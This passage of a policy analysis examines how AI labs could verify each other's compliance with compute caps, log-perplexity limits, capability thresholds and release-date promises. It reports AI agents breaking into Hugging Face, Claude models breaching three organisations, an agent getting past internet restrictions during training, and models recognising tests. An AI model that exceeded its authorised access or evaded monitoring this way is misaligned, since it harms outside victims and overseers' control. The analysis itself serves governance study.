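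A company can have a large model write training text for a smaller one, which is a form of *distillation*. Erdil thought that both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably learned from larger models in this way. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model that it never sells, then uses that model to teach a small one that takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If an agreement caps training at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts the large model's compute, the company has broken it, but everything a competitor can measure about the small model is consistent with the cap.

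Outsiders can sometimes tell that a model was trained on another model's outputs because the two make the same mistakes. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4o and several other companies' models in 36% to 50% of the cases where both models were wrong, which fits heavy training on their outputs. But this comparison works only with models that outsiders can query, so it would miss training on an unreleased one.

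According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, media reports indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving customers. A released model contains no record of how many experiments came before it.

### The wait for a release

None of these methods works until the company releases the model. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months and could have used it internally throughout. In the earlier example with d = 0.9, a four-month advantage is enough to make cheating worthwhile, so even a perfect measurement on release day would have come too late to deter a breach. A company can also lengthen the wait by releasing a smaller model first, and it may never release the one that broke the limit.

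### How large a breach a rival would notice

For a model that a company sells, the margin of error in a rival's estimate determines how large a breach the rival can detect. Suppose again that errors follow a bell curve on a ratio scale, and that the rival accuses the company only when the estimate exceeds the cap by more than the 90% margin of error. A company exactly at the cap then has a 5% chance of being falsely accused.

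If Erdil's factor of 2 for size is right and the guess about training tokens is good to within a factor of 3, the estimate of the training run is good to within a factor of about 4. Li's questions give a less precise size and also require a guess about the share of active parameters, which widens the margin to a factor of about 6. Both figures leave out post-training and teacher models.

| Margin of error | Breach caught half the time | Breach caught 95% of the time |
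|---|---|---|
| 3 (Epoch AI's "Confident") | 3 times the cap | 9 times |
| 4 (speed and price) | 4 times | 16 times |
| 6 (obscure facts) | 6 times | 36 times |
| 10 ("Likely") | 10 times | 100 times |
| 31 ("Speculative") | 31 times | about 960 times |

With a margin of 4 to 6, a company that used twice the permitted compute would have only a 15% to 20% chance of being accused, compared with 5% for one that stayed within the limit. Satellite images and permits are much better for detecting a company with twice the permitted total capacity.

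Competitors may do better than these figures suggest. A frontier developer knows the exact size, speed and training compute of its own models, so it can calibrate every method against systems much like its rival's, whereas academics have to rely on open models. Combining methods would also help where their errors are independent. But competitors' most important guesses are about what they know least, such as a new training method at another company.

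A competitor would therefore probably miss a training run that used less than about three times the compute limit, and would have a fair chance of suspecting one that used ten times the limit. By the rough comparison with GPQA scores, tripling the compute improves a model about as much as three months of progress in methods. That lead could be enough to tempt a company to break the limit.

The estimates would be more useful if the developer declared its model's active parameters and training tokens. Rivals could then check the parameters against the model's speed and, loosely, the tokens against the time the developer's data centres had available. But a developer could still understate the tokens by a factor of two or three without an obvious contradiction, so a limit on the size of a training run remains Checkable with access.

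## Capability limits and evaluation thresholds that companies measure themselves

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies limit how well their models predict text, which would save rivals from having to estimate compute. In a post on OpenAI's website, he asked developers to agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI. One milestone could be a successor to monitoring a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit and no date.

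Unlike a compute cap, a capability limit still applies when a company builds stronger models with less compute. In December, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less. If that is right, the 10²⁶ cap in the earlier examples would hardly have slowed Anthropic down. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a single run.

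### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, testers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This score is close to zero when the probability was high and grows as the probability falls. Log-perplexity is the average score over the whole test text. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 25%, the scores would be 0.11, 0.69 and 1.39, and its log-perplexity would be 0.73.

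OpenAI tests its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which Hindustan Times describes as held out, meaning OpenAI doesn't train on it. Pachocki gives rounded figures for two early models, and 机器之心 lists more exact ones for later models. The third column below converts each figure into the probability the model typically gave the correct token. The last column shows Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score (higher is better).

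| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% | – |

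Pachocki argues that new abilities have appeared at certain levels of log-perplexity without anyone predicting them. GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. He expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, and expects models at that level to be harder to audit and better at noticing tests. A limit on log-perplexity could give a warning before anyone knows which dangerous ability to test for. Mowshowitz points out that lower log-perplexity need not have caused the jump in mathematics, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

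Two days after the post, METR published an analysis of the figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After the trend changed in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. They excluded the unreleased model from the calculation.

The factor of seven is quite uncertain. 机器之心 reports that METR's range is 4 to 10, and that METR found the rise in OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index did not speed up as much. A given fall in log-perplexity therefore doesn't bring a fixed gain in ability. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI admits that its test text is small.

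METR's critics also dispute what caused the acceleration. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, thinks the default explanation should be the mundane one that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of research came to fruition in one model around March 2026. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, though he says AI has contributed to the design of the newest models. If gw and Pachocki are right, part of the fall was a one-off.

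The cause matters for anyone setting a limit because, from 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the fast rate and in about a year and a half at the old one. OpenAI can probably judge from its own experiments which rate is more likely, but a company negotiating with it would have to guess.

### Why figures from two companies don't compare

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and said he was responding in kind. Anthropic's figure fell from 0.313 for the first Claude, in March 2023, to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model. Each company measures on its own data and in its own units, so Kaplan says that only the shapes of the curves can be compared, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The difference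 between Anthropic's 0.225 and OpenAI's 0.732 therefore does not show that Anthropic's model made less than a third of the errors.

Error per token is hard to compare between companies, partly because they cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte text equally well, each with a total error of 200 units. If one company's software cuts the text into 250 tokens and the other's cuts it into 220, the first model scores 0.80 per token and the second 0.91. That gap of 0.11 is about the distance between GPT-4 and the level at which Pachocki saw transformative cybersecurity skills emerge, even though the two models are equally good. OpenAI's own series may contain a smaller version of this error, because the company changed how it cuts up text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz raises the concern that the graph doesn't correct for the change.

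Counting per byte solves this problem, since both models in the example score 0.20. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested that companies report their figures this way. Other differences would remain:

- **Training data.** A company that trains mostly on code will do well on OpenAI's test and perhaps badly on a test of novels. Pachocki says GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code too poorly for it to be a good guide to their general ability.
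- **Exposure to the test.** If 5% of the test text had leaked into the training data and the model had memorised it, a true score of 0.80 would drop to 0.76.
- **The floor.** No text is perfectly predictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible score on either company's test. Since mid-2024 OpenAI's figure and Anthropic's have both fallen by 19%. If the floors were 0.5 and 0.1, OpenAI would have covered 43% of the remaining distance and Anthropic 30%.

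Microsoft has made one direct comparison. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code, where the model scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underneath GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because both companies split text the same way. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test a special case, and Microsoft still measured its own model.

### Models that would pass the limit anyway

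Log-perplexity doesn't measure what post-training adds. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same log-perplexity, but Anthropic's capability score rises by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is the stronger model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet all have a log-perplexity of 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5. Pachocki lists this weakness himself. The weakness seems serious enough to rule out log-perplexity as the only limit, though it could still be one of several.

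A limit would also give companies a reason to make the figure worse. A company would gain if its model looked weaker than it is, whereas the usual worry about tests is that companies have seen the questions and score too well. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways to worsen the figure without weakening the finished product, such as changing how training winds down, adding a second training objective or leaving the test text in a format the model isn't used to. Customers don't choose a model for its log-perplexity, so a bad figure would barely hurt sales. To look weak on tests of the finished model, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor would find the lie more easily.

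Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier *reinforcement learning*, the part of post-training that rewards a model for completing tasks. One badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores, and Anthropic runs thousands of these training tasks. Kaplan compared four recent Claude models on an automated audit of bad behavior, where a lower score is better. The score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pretraining. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested.

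### What a checkable version would need

Rivals can't measure log-perplexity through a customer account. Log-perplexity describes the pretrained model, but the API gives access to the finished one, and companies now return few of the probabilities needed to calculate it. Someone with access to the pretrained model would have to measure it.

A third party could test models on a secret text that includes code and other kinds of writing, and report the results per byte. A company is unlikely to hand over its model weights, so the tester would have to send the text to the company's machines, where the company could keep a copy. The tester would then need new text for each round, and would have to rerun older models on it to keep results comparable between rounds.

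Keeping a test secret protects against models that have already seen it, but it doesn't stop a company from making its model look weak. To detect that, the tester would need the training records, which would also show whether the tested model is the one the company went on to develop and whether the company held back a better one. An embedded evaluator could probably see these records.

Pachocki concedes that OpenAI's disclosure gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. The tester should therefore report only whether a model was over the limit, like the third party that Coe and Vaynman suggest for arms control. With these arrangements, a limit on log-perplexity would be Checkable with access. For now, rivals must rely on what each company reports, although it is of some value that Microsoft and Anthropic published figures within two weeks of OpenAI.

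### Who decides that a model is dangerous

Companies already set capability thresholds in their own safety rules, choose the tests, run most of them and decide what the results mean. Outside testers sometimes take part, but they also depend on what the company tells them. For example, METR tested GPT-5 before its release, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

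The results appear in system cards. OpenAI's cards for GPT-6.2 cover whether the model gets around explicit restrictions, hides obstacles from users, takes destructive actions or obeys unauthorised requests from other AI agents. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes such tests as proxies, because nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet. Models also get better at recognising artificial set-ups, though this doesn't always make them behave better in tests than in real use. In one OpenAI study, the models most prone to "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about how someone will grade them) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

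Even an independent measurement can leave a lot to judgement. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had few tasks left that could show its upper limit.

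Suppose companies had agreed to add safeguards once a model could do eight hours of work. METR's central estimate puts Opus 4.6 over that line in February 2026, but the low end of the interval is under it. The result would also depend on which tasks a company chose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October its agents succeeded at 35% of its own research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. They did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to customers (25%). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as evidence that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Whether or not he is right, an honest company could cite its own tasks to show that it was under the line while a worried rival cited METR's to show that it was over.

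Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which it can cross if AI helps double the pace of progress, is just as hard to apply. METR's November assessment found capabilities advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier. After reading her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that "it looks like" Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But METR's interval includes rates both below and above a doubling, so the data don't settle whether it has.

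The wording of a threshold also affects how hard a company looks for danger. In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. On 1 September it declared that the model had. Astra was unreleased in August and customers couldn't test it between the two statements, so they had no way to know whether the model had improved or OpenAI had become surer of its judgement. If an agreement requires safeguards only once a company is sure, the company gains by testing less. Requiring them whenever the company can't rule the danger out is better for rivals, because a company that tests less then has to act sooner. This wording will sometimes require safeguards for a harmless model.

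### What a rival can rerun

Once a model is on sale, anyone can run public tests on it. Epoch AI runs its own evaluations, adds results from independent leaderboards and reports them all, which exposes a developer that published only its best scores. It warns that developers can also optimise models for particular tests, which makes the models look more capable than they are.

A rival that reruns a developer's tests on a released model can more easily show that the model has an ability than that it lacks one. If the rival gets the model to do something its developer said it couldn't, the developer's claim was wrong. If the rival fails, better prompts or tools might still have worked. Safeguards also limit what outsiders can test. A customer who asks a model to break into a computer mainly learns whether it refuses, while the developer can test a version with the safeguards switched off.

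Rivals can't rerun private tests. Anthropic's capability score draws on hundreds of tests, most of them internal. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of unofficial notes on Anthropic's documents, Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. Anthropic also tested its own models with their best internal settings but OpenAI's models with public settings. Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on this score is therefore weak evidence that it is the better model.

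Outsiders may not be able to test the strongest models. Rivals know about Anthropic's unreleased November model only because Anthropic told them. It scored 186.3, which is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, or three to four months of progress at the pace of Anthropic's releases since June.

### Reporting one's own failures

The most developed plan for a joint response to dangerous test results is three years old. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed five steps:

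1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, meaning that it shows such a capability, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer investigates and adds precautions.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But in the simplest version of their pausing scheme, other companies know to stop only if the company that failed a test reports it. Alaga and Schuett accept that by default the scheme has no monitoring or enforcement and would rely on goodwill. They also leave open what counts as failing a test, which they call one of the most difficult parts.

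One proposed remedy is a whistleblower programme. For a rough idea of how well it might work, suppose 30 employees know about a hidden failure, and each has an independent 1% chance per month of reporting it to someone who will tell the rivals. The chance that the rivals find out is then 26% a month, slightly above the 22% needed to deter a breach in the earlier example, where d = 0.9 and T − R = 2. If only 10 employees know, the chance is below 10%, which is too low to deter a breach.

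A company can also avoid a failure without hiding anything. It can test late, write an easier test or put little effort into eliciting the ability, and then truthfully report that the model passed. A whistleblower would have little to report except a suspicion. A company could also be tempted to report failures too readily under this scheme. If its own next model is months away, it could announce a doubtful failure with little harm to itself and stop a rival that is about to release a model.

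Companies reported crossing their own thresholds in 2026. OpenAI did so with Astra, and Anthropic told its investors that it had crossed its own. This is mildly encouraging, but neither report committed any other company to a pause. A company might be much less forthcoming if its announcement would stop work across the industry and its staff, investors and competitors would all blame it.

Alaga and Schuett's third version replaces self-reporting with a single auditor, which tests every developer's models and notifies all the developers when a model fails. They think a third party might also ease the problems with competition law. This is the only one of their voluntary versions in which rivals wouldn't have to trust each other's announcements. The auditor would still have to know which models exist, and the developers would have to give it versions without safeguards.

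Rivals would then need to know that a paused company had really stopped. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises this problem with Anthropic's postponed training run, since nobody outside saw the original start date and nobody will see the new one. It still argues that Anthropic moved something, because the company's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Companies could use the same legal risk to make their promises more credible by reporting failed tests and pauses in their filings to investors. That would work only for companies that sell shares to the public, and only for claims specific enough for a court to find false.

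## Release dates, which everyone sees, and internal use, which outsiders do not

A promise not to sell a new model before a set date is the easiest of the eight provisions to check, because a rival can open an account and see whether the model is available, without filings or auditors. But the promise covers only what a company offers customers, and the company can still use the model extensively internally before releasing it.

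### Why a promise about release dates nearly enforces itself

Suppose two companies agree not to release their next frontier models before 1 March, and one releases its model in February. It has to announce the model to earn anything from it, so its rival finds out the same day. The chance of detection is practically 100%, nobody is likely to mistake something else for a release, and both companies see the same evidence. In the earlier example with d = 0.9, a company loses 9 if it is caught, so releasing early would be worthwhile only if it gained more than 9. If rivals had only a 22% chance of noticing, a gain of just over 2 would be enough.

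Rivals can also respond quickly to a broken release promise by releasing a model of their own. A frontier developer often has a finished model that it hasn't released, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in November 2026, and it can put that model on sale within weeks, whereas matching a secret training run would take months. A company with no finished model can't respond this way, so the promise is weaker between a leader and a company well behind it. A release like this can also put everyone else at risk, because the developer may have been holding the model back for safety reasons.

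These companies depend heavily on new models for income. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic's prospectus shows that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue. A company that delays a release alone could lose many customers to a rival with a better model. If all the leading companies wait, customers have no better model to switch to and will mostly keep paying for the older ones. An agreement on release dates therefore removes much of the cost of waiting, but it also lets a company that releases early take customers from all the others.

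In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Reuters, September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal). OpenAI made this decision alone, but if it had promised Anthropic to hold the model back, Anthropic could have checked on any day in October by looking at OpenAI's list of models. OpenAI also paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios reports Altman's statement that the incident forced the pause, but competitors could not see which training runs stopped or when they restarted.

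A promise about release is Visible only if outsiders can see whether its condition has been met. Anyone can check a promise to wait until 1 March, or until a named outside tester has published its results. But if a company promises to wait until it has tested a model thoroughly, rivals will see the release but not the testing.

### Previews, selected customers and new names

Amodei says that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. But Anthropic announced the model in April, calling it too dangerous for the public, and techtrenches.dev reports that an unauthorised group got access to it the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that Anthropic let partners use Mythos to find and fix security vulnerabilities before its wider release. If the companies had agreed not to release such a model before June, a rival could have accused Anthropic of a breach in April.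 Anthropic could have replied that a few partners fixing security holes were not customers. Both positions seem reasonable, so the agreement would have needed to specify whether partner access counted as a release.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon was also publicly known but not generally available. Google announced it on 30 September with restricted access (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, October 2026). After Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, Mowshowitz still described Argon as in its evaluation period (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

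The companies could borrow the definition of "deploy" in California's AI safety law, SB 53. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it means making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Under that definition, Anthropic deployed Mythos when it gave the model to partners. But outside safety testers are third parties too, so the companies would want an exception for them. A company could then describe its first hundred business customers as testers. Limiting the number of testers would help prevent this, as would banning companies from charging them.

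Private previews are also harder to notice than public releases. If a company lets ten banks try a model under confidentiality agreements, its rivals will learn about it only if somebody talks. A promise that covers such previews is therefore Checkable with access, even though a promise about general release is Visible.

A company can also release a model under a new name. OpenAI later published system cards for GPT-6.2, and a promise not to release "GPT-6.1 Astra" would have allowed this even if the new model were the old one with a little more training. Comparing two models' wrong answers can reveal shared weights, but outsiders would have to query both models, and OpenAI never sold them access to GPT-6.1 Astra. SB 53 addresses this by also covering "substantially modified" versions of a model, but each company decides for itself which modifications are substantial. A pact could instead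 cover any model that beats the company's best released one on agreed public tests. Rivals can rerun those tests, although the results depend on how hard the tester tries to get the best out of a model.

### What a company can do with a model it doesn't sell

In 2024 Anthropic announced that a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus would come out "later this year", and then dropped those words from its website. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts two explanations. Bloomberg reported that the timetable had slipped amid wider disappointment with large training runs. SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had finished the model, found it performed well, and kept it in-house to write training text for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help grade that model's answers. Anthropic had a commercial reason to do this, because large models are expensive to run. It charged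 $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus and $15 for Sonnet.

If SemiAnalysis was right, a rule about release dates would have missed a model that was already helping Anthropic compete. Competitors couldn't have told whether Opus had failed or was useful internally, because either way they would have seen only that it hadn't been released.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to keep more of their models for internal use. They give two reasons why this could become more attractive than selling access. A company whose AI could do the work of AI researchers might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, which could be worth far more than subscriptions. And if whoever first builds extremely capable AI takes most of the market, a company gains by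 keeping competitors from using its best model or learning what it can do.

Stix and colleagues found only limited public evidence that companies were keeping models for internal use instead of selling them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a system that imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI appears to have held it back out of caution. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. These cases show that companies sometimes hold models back for months, but not that they are giving up on selling them.

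So far, the events of 2026 count against the stronger version of their prediction. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept releasing frontier models, and Anthropic depends on new models for most of its revenue, which it needs to pay for chips. But internal use also seems to be more valuable than before. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan built on "closing the loop", or having AI build its own successors, and as a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. METR's November assessment, as summarised by techtrenches.dev, attributed around 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress to the company's own use of AI. The companies therefore seem to be using their newest models internally first and then selling them.

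If a pact covers only releases and delays each one by three months, the company with the best unreleased model gets three more months to use it alone. Its rivals can't test the model during that time, so they lack their main evidence of how far behind they are.

Models in internal use may also expose the public to different risks. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal model may be able to read private code or launch training runs. They add that a model can go from an experiment to something the staff rely on without any clear moment of deployment. Even an honest company might therefore struggle to say when internal use began. A limit on internal use would be Checkable with access, but only if the companies had first agreed on what counts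 as use.

### Anthropic's six weeks and its fourteen days

In November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily took two steps that concern the period before release. It postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January and began the 14-day trial of Amodei's waiting period.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's reasons for the postponement. The company had raised the safety and security standards it wanted to meet before training, and needed time to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment with human values. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called the six-week delay substantial because only a few months often separate the leading US companies, and the gap to Chinese models is generally six to 12 months.

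Amodei also argues more generally that one company acting alone can pull the others towards better practices by showing that they are possible, and that it has more influence when it is ahead. In the second essay he calls this a "real tension", since a leader also speeds up the whole field. There he also presents the voluntary steps as a way to show that Anthropic believes in its proposed law. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

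Outsiders can confirm neither date, as the critic behind techtrenches.dev objects, and Anthropic alone decides when its security work is good enough for training to start. Meanwhile, it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. As the critic admits, Anthropic was also withholding some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improved. Customers could partly see that it was holding those models back, but they could not see the delay to the training run.

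A competitor would have trouble finding out from outside when the training starts, since training and serving customers look alike in satellite images and Anthropic rents computing from several suppliers. Google, which owns part of Anthropic and rents chips to it, is better placed than other competitors because it might notice a very large new job in its own data centres. Its contracts presumably restrict what it can do with that knowledge.

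The 14-day wait is even harder for outsiders to see. If the new model would double the speed of Anthropic's research, breaking the rule would gain the company about two weeks of ordinary progress, which is a small temptation. But a rival would have almost no chance of noticing, so fear of its reaction wouldn't deter Anthropic. The promise would depend on Anthropic's managers wanting to keep it and on its staff being willing to complain if they don't.

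The post's most useful criticism is that Amodei's essay mentions nobody who checks the 14 days, logs which jobs used the new model or publishes the log. The essay suggests only that an evaluator could judge whether a piece of work counts as safety research. Anthropic could fix much of this with little effort by giving an outside evaluator the planned date of each training run before changing that date, and a record of every job that used a new model in its first two weeks. Both promises are Checkable with access, but for now outsiders are taking Anthropic's word for them, although Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

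### Whether the prospectus adds credibility

Anthropic told investors about the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, five weeks before the essay, and gave its length as "more than a month". Investors in the United States can sue over materially false statements in a prospectus, which is why even the critic on techtrenches.dev believes that Anthropic delayed something.

The prospectus is also better evidence than a blog post because in it Anthropic told people about to buy its shares that a product would be delayed, which is bad news for them. Yeni Şafak reports that it warned them, too, that less cautious competitors might improve their models faster. A company that only wanted to look responsible would more naturally have told the public first.

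Rivals can learn much less from most of the document's warnings. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, who says that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. A company risks little by saying that something might go wrong, and the statement is hard to disprove. The sentence about the delay, by contrast, describes a decision Anthropic had already made.

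Still, "more than a month" gives neither a start nor an end date, and the company is free to change a plan described in a prospectus. The legal protection also does little for a rival, because shareholders sue when they lose money. If Anthropic quietly began training in early December, it would get its next model sooner and its shares would probably be worth more, so investors would have no loss to sue over. The law would help mainly if the secret came out and the share price fell.

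The prospectus doesn't cover the 14-day rule, which Anthropic announced later. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but would do the rest of "pacing" only if the whole industry did. The 14-day trial goes a little further but has no comparable legal backing. OpenAI has made no such filing because, according to Yeni Şafak, it plans to delay its listing until 2027. Anthropic therefore can't expect the same kind of evidence from its closest competitor soon.

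### How long outsiders took to learn of the 2026 incidents

Several of the year's incidents involved models running inside companies, so they give some idea of how long internal activity stays hidden. The dates for the Hugging Face incident come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and METR's investigation of the same month. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations*, and Press Trust of India (September 2026) covered the later OpenAI incident in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models*.

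| What happened | When | Who revealed it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 5 days from the start |
| The intruders were OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | OpenAI, which made the connection on 20 July | At least 9 days |
| About 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack | 11–13 July | METR, 26 August | 46 days |
| Claude models breached three organisations during badly configured tests | From April | Anthropic, 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
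| An agent in an OpenAI training run got past internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI, by 25 September | At most 5 days |

Only the break-in at Hugging Face was revealed by its victim, and Hugging Face didn't know whose agents were responsible. In the other cases, outsiders relied on the developer or on investigators whom the developer had let in. The longest delay, for the Claude breaches, was about as long as the delay at which detection stopped deterring a breach in the earlier example. Anthropic disclosed those breaches two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, when many people had started asking what AI agents did during tests. Without that attention, it might have taken longer.

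In each of these incidents, an agent reached someone else's system. Axios reports that the July attack also targeted the cloud company Modal Labs. A model that misbehaved only on its developer's machines would have left no outside victim to raise an alarm, and one that did excellent research there wouldn't have caused an incident at all. The delays in the table are therefore probably shorter than those for ordinary internal use, which may never become public.

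### What the law makes companies report

New laws give governments some information about internal use. They apply mainly to large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Rules | What a company must report about internal use | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk; critical safety incidents | Summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets; incidents within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
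| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | Summaries every three months; incidents within 72 hours | DIGIT, an office within the Department of Financial Services |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | A high-level description of its safety process; serious incidents | Throughout a model's life | EU regulators |

California and New York both require incident reports to state whether internal use was involved (CounselStack's copy of the Californian statute; Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to warn the police or another suitable authority. Large developers operating in New York must also register with the state by the day the law takes effect, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

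California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths or injuries resulting from the theft of model weights or loss of control, and harm on a catastrophic scale, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit such deception and only if catastrophic risk materially increases. The attack on Hugging Face took place during a test of cyber skills, and nobody has reported that it hurt anyone, so a lawyer could argue that OpenAI had no duty to report it.

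A company can also report on time more than 72 hours after an incident begins. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that New York counts the 72 hours from when a company determines that an incident happened, or knows facts that reasonably suggest one. OpenAI connected the July attack to its own agents nine days after it began. If the 72 hours had started then, a report filed on 23 July, 12 days after the attack began, would have been on time.

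The definition of a frontier model may leave a bigger gap. The legal count of training compute includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. If McCandlish's figures for the 2026 Claude models also include all three, most of those models fall below the threshold, and neither state's law would require Anthropic to assess the risks of using them internally, however capable they are.

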